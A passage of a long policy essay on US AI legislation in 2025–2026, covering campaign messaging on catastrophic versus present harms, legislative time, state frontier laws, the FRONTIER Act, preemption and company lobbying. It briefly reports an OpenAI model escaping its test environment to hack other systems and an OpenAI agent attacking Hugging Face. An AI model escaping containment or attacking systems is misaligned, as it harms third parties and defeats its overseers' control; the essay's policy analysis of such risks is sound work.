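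A larger British trial points the same way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, describes an experiment in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The post also compares about 300 people at Pause AI's largest protest with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest and a small town can win a fight over one building.

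Pressure over data centres or chatbots may produce only rules about data centres and chatbots. Moving a data centre to another county does not make the models it trains safer, and a law requiring age checks for chatbot users does not restrain a system that copies itself to new machines. If campaigners stopped discussing catastrophic risks, loss of control would be neglected most, because security agencies will keep raising misuse anyway. The post's best counterexample is Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, led to a law much broader than the original complaint. But all of that law concerns online services, and the post describes the overlap between narrow harms and frontier-risk governance as the least proven part of its argument.

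Warning openly about extinction can also win support. According to the same post, ControlAI's team of three used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, from 50% to 70%. The audience was unusual, since few groups of voters would start at 50%, but people who already knew the subject moved less, which suggests that the arguments were new to many of the others.

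The public may be indifferent partly because it has seen little about AI's risks. *We should have focused on AI risk communication*, a 2026 forum post, says that hardly anyone addresses the wider public about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's videos on its own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the results of the message tests as well, since everyone in them read the material.

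A compromise is to begin with present harms and move on to catastrophe in the same message. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The message next names catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens people on its own, and ends by calling for government testing, incident reports and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. Engagious found that this worked with men and women on both the left and the right. The OpenAI incident is also a familiar example of loss of control, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought was lacking.

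Engagious' order still includes catastrophe, and its demands would be relevant to loss of control even if most supporters joined because of their electricity bills. A campaign that dropped the last two steps might recruit just as many people, but its supporters would have no reason to object if legislators left out measures against loss of control. The Center for AI Safety said it issued its 2023 statement because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. An official who privately shares that concern will find it even harder to voice if specialists stop mentioning it.

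## Whether bills on present harms use up the time for catastrophic-risk laws

Legislators who are concerned about catastrophe still have to find time to act on that concern. Legislative bandwidth, the amount of lawmaking a legislature can manage in one session, is limited at several points. A committee chair chooses which bills get a hearing and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward. Few aides know enough about AI to draft a workable bill. Party leaders decide which bills the whole chamber votes on. A sponsor can ask colleagues for only so many favours, so one who has just fought for a chatbot law may not want to start again on frontier models.

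The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that committees let Congress work on many subjects at once, but its leaders can take up only a few major issues at a time. Most issues therefore go through long periods of neglect and short bursts of activity. If AI follows this pattern, a burst devoted entirely to chatbots could delay rules for frontier AI by several years.

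Some bills take up far more time than others. On 13 January 2026 the Senate used unanimous consent, a procedure that can take minutes, to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. This bill on a present harm used almost none of the Senate's time, yet Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that it had got no further by June. Contested bills, by contrast, compete for days of debate.

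The House had a similar backlog. In September, ten members from both parties wrote to House leaders that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The letter followed cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Congressional leaders save floor time by packaging unrelated matters into one bill. This can help catastrophic-risk rules, because a budget or defence bill that Congress must pass can carry a provision that would never get a vote by itself. It can also hurt them, because negotiators can drop a provision to win votes for the rest of the package, or use the package to repeal a rule that nobody would repeal openly.

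### What displacement predicts

If bills on present harms displace frontier bills, then among otherwise similar states, those that legislate most on other AI subjects should be less likely to pass frontier laws. Frontier bills should mostly fail for lack of a hearing or a vote, and they should do better when other AI lawmaking slows down. If the obstacle is opposition, the bills should instead be voted down, narrowed in negotiation or vetoed.

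The first prediction looks wrong. California and New York passed the first frontier laws in 2025, the same year they passed the companion-chatbot laws that most of the chatbot laws enacted in 2026 build on. But both are large states with Democratic majorities and well-staffed legislatures, so they can pass more laws of every kind. Testing the prediction requires knowing what California would have done with fewer chatbot bills, which a comparison with a small state can't show.

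The slowdown in 2026 gives a slightly better test. By 1 July the states had enacted 10% fewer AI laws than by the same date in 2025, and only 29 states had enacted any, down from 39. If present-harm bills had been using up a fixed amount of time, legislatures should have had more time for frontier bills. Yet by Babwah Brennen's count only a handful of states introduced bills like California's and New York's, and only Illinois was about to enact one. This evidence against displacement is weak, because some of the fall reflects the fact that several legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years. A count of bills would also miss any displacement that happens before a bill is introduced, when an aide decides what to draft.

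### Three frontier laws and a fragment

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

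Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the third state frontier law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. It also bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

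The Illinois audits check whether a company kept its own commitments, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. They don't test whether those commitments were good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. This may be one reason legislators found the bill easy to support. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026), which cites NBC News.

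Of the states, Connecticut looks most like a case of displacement. Its legislators limited dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts what customers pay, but took only whistleblower protection from the frontier laws, leaving out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. A legislature short of time might do that, but so might one under pressure from developers, since whistleblower protection burdens them less than the other requirements.

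Competition for legislative time doesn't fully explain Colorado's case either. Its legislators spent part of the 2026 session replacing the state's AI discrimination law with a narrower one, which reduced protection. New York's governor also had a frontier law amended before it took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state frontier bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Broad discrimination rules and strict catastrophic-risk rules both seem to have struggled because of how much they required rather than a lack of time.

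California, New Jersey and Massachusetts were still considering frontier or chatbot bills in July. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026), published on 1 December, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers. She adds that Massachusetts legislators are still asking how far they can go, so the state has probably not passed a frontier law. Trahan doesn't mention New Jersey, and she names only the state frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Virginia's new law on independent verification bodies imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

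### The coalition against the moratorium

The biggest threat to state frontier laws has come from Congress. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their main budget bill, and the House passed the bill. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. Trahan points out that the ban would have voided SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they took effect and prevented the Illinois law.

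Most of the people who defeated the ban had concerns other than catastrophic risk. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, many of them because they enforce consumer-protection law. So did 17 Republican governors, who objected to losing state powers. Child-safety groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots and online abuse, and musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices. Catastrophic-risk groups also campaigned against the ban, but were one part of a much larger coalition.

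This is the strongest evidence in American politics that work on present harms helps catastrophic-risk governance. That work fits the definition of a complement, because drafting a state frontier law is worth more if Congress doesn't then forbid it. The outcome may also have been partly luck. In the final days Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban that exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. She then withdrew from the deal, and the lopsided vote followed. If the deal had held, child-safety groups and musicians would have had much less reason to fight the ban, and state frontier laws would have had no exemption.

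President Trump's executive order of December 2025 took a similar approach. It called for preemption to spare state laws on child safety and data centres, but not frontier rules. It also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and directed officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House had already tried to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill. Exemptions like those for child safety and data centres probably weaken the coalition defending state laws more than any argument about innovation could, because each one gives some of its members a reason to stop opposing preemption.

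### From a package to a single bill

In June 2026 Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered far more than frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office lists tougher penalties for AI fraud, a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech, AI scholarships, layoff notices, grants for open-source security and a review of liquid cooling in data centres. The frontier part would have made the main state requirements national and added independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

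A package this broad gives many members a reason to vote yes, but it also lets several committees claim a part of it, and each can delay it. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier part alone as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post by a supporter, calls this fast for Congress on any subject.

The separate bill was stronger in some ways. The June summary has no power to halt a model, whereas the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes emergency orders in detail:

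- The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would need a fresh finding.
- The developer could challenge the order in federal court.
- Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act also covers developers that SB 53 misses. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's start at $50 million for developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that raises billions but sells little could therefore escape SB 53's heavier duties and still fall under the FRONTIER Act. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need continuing assessment by a verification organisation.

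Under the standard for that assessment, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could meet this standard while still carrying a substantial chance of disaster.

Separating the frontier part also removed protection for whistleblowers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the June draft protected them across the industry, but the July bill dropped this completely. Under the July bill, an employee could report a danger to the new federal office through a confidential channel and then lose their job for it.

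### Who pays for preemption

Many Republicans and companies want federal rules to preempt state laws, and the two drafts would put the burden of preemption on different people. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws specifically about developing AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with national versions. It would also have removed California's requirement that developers summarise their training data, and part of its requirement to watermark AI-generated media, in return for narrower reporting and voluntary standards. In effect, the draft would have given up some transparency rules for today's products in exchange for national rules on catastrophic risk.

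The draft expressly kept state laws on how companies use and deploy AI, as well as general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, therefore went too far in objecting that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). But the draft could have blocked a new state child-safety law aimed specifically at how developers train their models, such as one requiring them to keep abusive images out of the data.

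The July bill narrowed preemption to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so preemption now falls almost entirely on laws written to prevent catastrophe. Its summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The bill leaves in place general laws, state laws protecting minors and rules on how AI is used.

| Proposal | Protection against catastrophe | Effect on state law |
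|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and possible loss of broadband money |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency power to halt a model | Overrides only frontier catastrophic-risk rules |
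| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws, scope unpublished |

This is a good trade if the federal rules work better than the state laws they replace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three state laws together provide 10 units of protection a year, and that federal rules would provide 25 once working. The June draft's main frontier duties would have expired after three years, along with its preemption. The state laws would have provided 30 units in that time. The federal rules would match them only if they were fully working within 1.8 years, leaving 1.2 years at 25 units a year.

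Developers could publish frameworks almost at once, but the government would have to write rules for the verifiers and license them before they could start work. The strongest part of the system could well be delayed by nearly two years. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would remove most of the risk.

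The narrower preemption changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the June draft the best federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, later called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements chosen by Trahan's office. Trahan is a sponsor of the bill, though several of the people quoted also list its flaws.

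It is hard to tell whether groups like Public Knowledge came around to the bill because its catastrophe provisions improved or because the laws they care about were now safe. If the second reason mattered more, the sponsors have openly done what the 2025 deal tried to do, and the state frontier laws have lost some of their defenders. Unlike the 2025 deal, the bill offers something valuable in return. But negotiators could later weaken the federal duties and leave the preemption in place, and child-safety groups would then have little reason to object.

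Voters don't seem to like the exchange. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports polls by the Tech Oversight Project in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, and 63% of Trahan's said the same of local laws. The wording makes opposition more likely, since few people would favour weakening a law against catastrophe without hearing what would replace it.

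### A cancelled markup

The clearest case of displacement comes from the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup due before the August recess, saying child-safety legislation should come first. By September, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing such risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Cruz said the committee might hold a markup after all.

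Bills on present harms therefore did take committee time from frontier bills, at least for some weeks. But "child safety first" may not have been the chair's real reason. It is also a convenient explanation when negotiators haven't settled the hard questions, and according to Stan, they were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

Similar pressure built up in the House. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a September markup and new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In December Trahan was still revising the bill. Every unpassed bill dies when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors have to start again, so a few weeks' delay in summer can set a bill back by much longer.

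Waiting may also have improved the bill. Trahan's planned revisions, published after the November election, would put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and require developers to report near misses. They would also let the government order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, whereas the July version allowed a halt only when the risk was imminent. The revisions also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A bill passed in September would probably have contained none of these changes, and Congress might not have returned to the subject for years.

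Different offices can also draft AI proposals at the same time. On the same Wednesday in October, a House Democrat published a draft proposal to help people harmed by AI sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Such proposals start to compete when they need the same committee chair's attention or the same week on the floor.

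### Other reasons frontier laws are rare

A state legislator with plenty of time might still skip a bill on frontier models, because a fourth state law would add little. The same few companies are already subject to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and anyone can read what they publish in California. By contrast, Colorado's rules on hiring software don't help a job applicant in Ohio. Slow spread is therefore weaker evidence of neglect for frontier laws than for most others. If redundancy matters, later states would tend to add something new instead of copying, as with Illinois's audits and California's plan to certify evaluators.

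Some legislators also think the federal government should handle the subject. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Fear of the federal government may discourage states too, but the data don't show it clearly. By July, 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law this year, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States that had enacted one stood to receive less broadband money on average ($742 million) than those that had not ($921 million), as expected if the threat worked. But Babwah Brennen calculates that the averages become $874 million and $780 million once California passes a law, and a comparison that one state can reverse doesn't support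 a conclusion.

The lack of local victims, discussed earlier, probably matters more. Until 2026 nobody could testify about a model that had escaped its developer, but the Hugging Face attack changed that to some extent. Members who had worked on separate AI bills signed one letter in which they called recent incidents "warning shots" and asked leaders to find time. Jones and Baumgartner would expect attention to arrive this way, and it suggests an incident can expand the time available for AI as a whole.

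Opposition explains more of what has happened to AI bills than lack of time does. The legislatures of California, New York and Colorado all had time to pass their bills, but California's governor vetoed a stricter frontier bill in 2024, New York amended its law, and Colorado narrowed its law after passing it. In Congress, opposition and lack of time are harder to separate, because leaders are most reluctant to schedule bills that divide their own party.

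The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, so present-harm bills and frontier bills will both have more sympathetic committee chairs. Trahan wants Congress to deal with jobs, liability and AI-enabled attacks as well as catastrophe. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or avoid one by offering President Trump something the administration wants, such as the limits on state AI laws it has wanted since 2025. A package that protected children and workers but preempted state frontier laws might attract enough votes from both parties to pass, even if it placed only weak federal duties on developers.

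## Company policy teams and rules aimed at catastrophe

Any federal bill will also face lobbying from the companies it would regulate. Their policy staff have taken part in every major fight over a frontier AI law since 2024, often as opponents but sometimes as supporters. A company that supports a rule on itself may be forestalling, which means backing a mild rule to prevent a stricter one.

On the day a company endorses a bill, sincere support looks the same as an attempt to forestall stricter rules. The amendments the company seeks give some evidence, since a sincere supporter asks for changes that make a duty workable, while a company trying to forestall regulation tries to remove anything that could force it to change what it does. But a company that honestly doubts regulators' competence will also ask for weaker enforcement. Whether the company seeks federal preemption is a better test,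 because a sincere supporter has little reason to override state laws until a federal law protects people at least as well. The best test is probably how the company reacts to the next, stricter bill, since a company trying to forestall regulation will cite the mild law as a reason to go no further.

### SB 1047

In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), developers would have had to test whether a model could enable mass-casualty attacks, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would also have had to be able to switch off models they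 controlled and to submit safety plans to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint also mentions compulsory outside audits.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta argued that developers would be less likely to release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they feared being held responsible for what other people did with the code. Google, Meta and Microsoft all wrote long letters that said little about the whistleblower protections. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup investor Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this; the criminal penalty was for lying to the state about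 a model's design or tests.

Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that no amendment could fix the bill and asked for a national approach. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts, although the main federal commitments on testing frontier models were voluntary. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, was unusual among the heads of large developers in publicly supporting the bill.

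OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that only the federal government had the expertise to handle weapons risks and that states competing for the few qualified people would spread that expertise too thinly. This is a reasonable concern, but the company's letter offered little to replace the bill. OpenAI endorsed three federal bills, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, supported AI research resources and funded AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have required anything of developers. OpenAI also suggested that states work instead on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. The company was encouraging state legislators to work on present harms and leave catastrophe to Congress, which had passed no law on it.

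Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as written, though it agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety plan, but did not want the state to decide what the plan should contain. If a catastrophe then happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to:

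- drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division
- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting an incident
- limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the safety plan or false statements about it
- let the state act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk

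Some of these requests were clearly useful. One corrected wording that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Anthropic's central proposal is weaker because it would have left the threat of liability as the main reason to write a good plan, and liability deters too little when a company could never pay for the harm it caused.

Legislators accepted many of the changes and dropped the agency. In August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but it still worried about the audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It also advised the state to minimise collateral burdens, because people might otherwise associate all regulation of catastrophic risk with bad rules.

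Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, so it might give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. These criteria suit a discrimination law, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen can do so in an ordinary chat. Newsom also pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. That is some evidence that laws on present harms make it easier to reject a bill on catastrophic risk, though he might well have vetoed this one without them.

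### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

The following year Wiener wrote SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's requirement for outside audits and its approach to liability. Wiener's office said that the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying that federal rules would be better but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted (Anthropic 2025).

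A month earlier, OpenAI had asked for a way around the new state requirements. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company with a federal testing agreement might never have had to publish a safety framework, and California would have had no rule of its own to enforce if the company later abandoned the agreement.

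Legislators weakened SB 53 late in the process. According to the California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic had asked in 2024 for contractors to be excluded, but the analysis does not show who secured any of these concessions.

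In New York, the most important change was the removal of an audit requirement that the legislature had passed as part of the RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the removal to heavy industry influence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had pressed Governor Hochul to bring the law closer to California's. Calvin has fought OpenAI over several bills and received a subpoena from it, but the company's own account is similar. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Lehane said that OpenAI had particular success in California and New York by working through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had shaped the governor's decisions.

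The European Union asked companies for more than California did. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the safety and security chapter covers safety frameworks, outside evaluation and reports of serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty.

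xAI's choice is a useful counterexample to the idea that companies resist rules on catastrophe more than other rules. A copyright rule affects the data a company trains on every day, while a safety framework mostly writes down what its staff already do. Signatures are otherwise weak evidence of support, since the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

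In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes. According to Fortune (2026), it would have covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harms from weapons of mass destruction. The protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and met one further condition (PPC Land), so carelessness alone would apparently not have removed it. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

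Within weeks OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits. This surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315, while several trade associations opposed it. TechNet told legislators that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argued that nobody licenses or certifies such auditors. This criticism was fair, and amendments requested by Anthropic, a state agency, a safety group and Senate Republicans partly addressed it by defining who may audit. The amendments also gave companies until 2028 and made clear that the law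 created no new civil liability.

The Massachusetts Senate then passed a requirement that developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risk. This would have been much stricter than the Illinois audits, which only check whether a company kept its own commitments. Anthropic and the safety groups supported the Massachusetts requirement, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI wrote to legislators suggesting something like the Illinois law instead.

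### Federal law and the antitrust suit

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws. When Congress refused, the company tried what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that wants to preempt those same states' laws. The super PAC has spent more than $1 million against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in a race for Congress. The president's donations are not company policy, but they make it harder to believe that OpenAI regards state laws as more than a second choice.

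*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) welcomed the draft Great American AI Act in July 2026 as a productive step. It asked for federal testing, independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protection, and warned states against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews of models. The list did not include a licence to build frontier models or a government power to halt one. In June, Anthropic told Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic drew criticism when its own draft bill leaked in October, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive.

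| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies and associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | For, if companies decide the content | Sought a way around California's rule in 2025; for by 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted the EU version; Meta did not |
| Incident reports | For, with 15 days to report | For by 2026 | Same split over the EU code |
| Outside audits | Wary in 2024; for yearly audits in Illinois and four-monthly evaluations in Massachusetts | For yearly audits in Illinois; against the Massachusetts rule | Google against the Massachusetts rule; TechNet against the Illinois audits |
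| Liability for catastrophe | For, where a poor safety plan contributed | Backed a shield in Illinois | Meta against liability for modified open models |
| Halt authority or licensing | Accepted state action against imminent catastrophe in 2024; against a new agency | Not among its federal requests | Little public support |
| Preemption | Only in return for a rigorous federal law | Sought it in 2025; now also backs matching state laws | Many associations want one national standard |

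Companies could also agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but that became legally riskier in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

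The suit may fail, since several executives can publicly favour a slowdown without having agreed to one. But even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep staff out of joint discussions about delaying a release. However, American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. The suit therefore makes private coordination a poorer substitute for legislation, and gives companies that want to slow down together a stronger reason to lobby for a rule that binds them all.

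### Why companies support some rules

Companies support state policymaking partly by sharing knowledge that officials lack. When Anthropic complained that SB 1047 demanded fixed testing procedures, it was drawing on its first attempt to apply its own safety policy, which had exposed many ambiguities. But Anthropic also argued against creating the state office that might have developed such expertise, and OpenAI argued that states should not compete for the people who have it. Relying on company experts is sensible for one bill, but over ten years it could leave the state unable to tell when their advice is self-serving.

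A wish for uniform rules explains much of what OpenAI has done, including its opposition in Massachusetts. It does not explain OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois, which departed from the other two states' rules. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, complained about that departure. Uniform rules also don't require a liability shield.

The startups suspect that large companies want to raise their rivals' costs. Engine, which lobbies for startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the shared state template "may suit the largest developers" and worries that it will affect companies that build on their models. A leaked draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws went further and blamed a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. The suspicion has some basis, since a $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a company with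 $500 million and 0.05% from one with $10 billion. But companies below $500 million are exempt from the audits, so large companies would gain this advantage only over a few middle-sized developers. The fight over SB 1047 is weak evidence about this motive, because that bill largely exempted smaller companies and so gave the large ones no such advantage.

A wish to forestall stricter rules explains OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's. OpenAI sought preemption before any federal law could replace what states might do, and used Illinois's law as an argument against a stricter one in Massachusetts. Lehane told Politico that the question in the large Democratic states was never whether regulation would come, but "what kind." He also said his plan copied the industry's work on privacy, where lobbyists had obtained similar laws across the country. Privacy advocates regarded many of those laws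 as giveaways because they did not let people sue. However, OpenAI accepted audits it could probably have resisted, and Calvin thought its approach in Illinois looked like a deliberate change.

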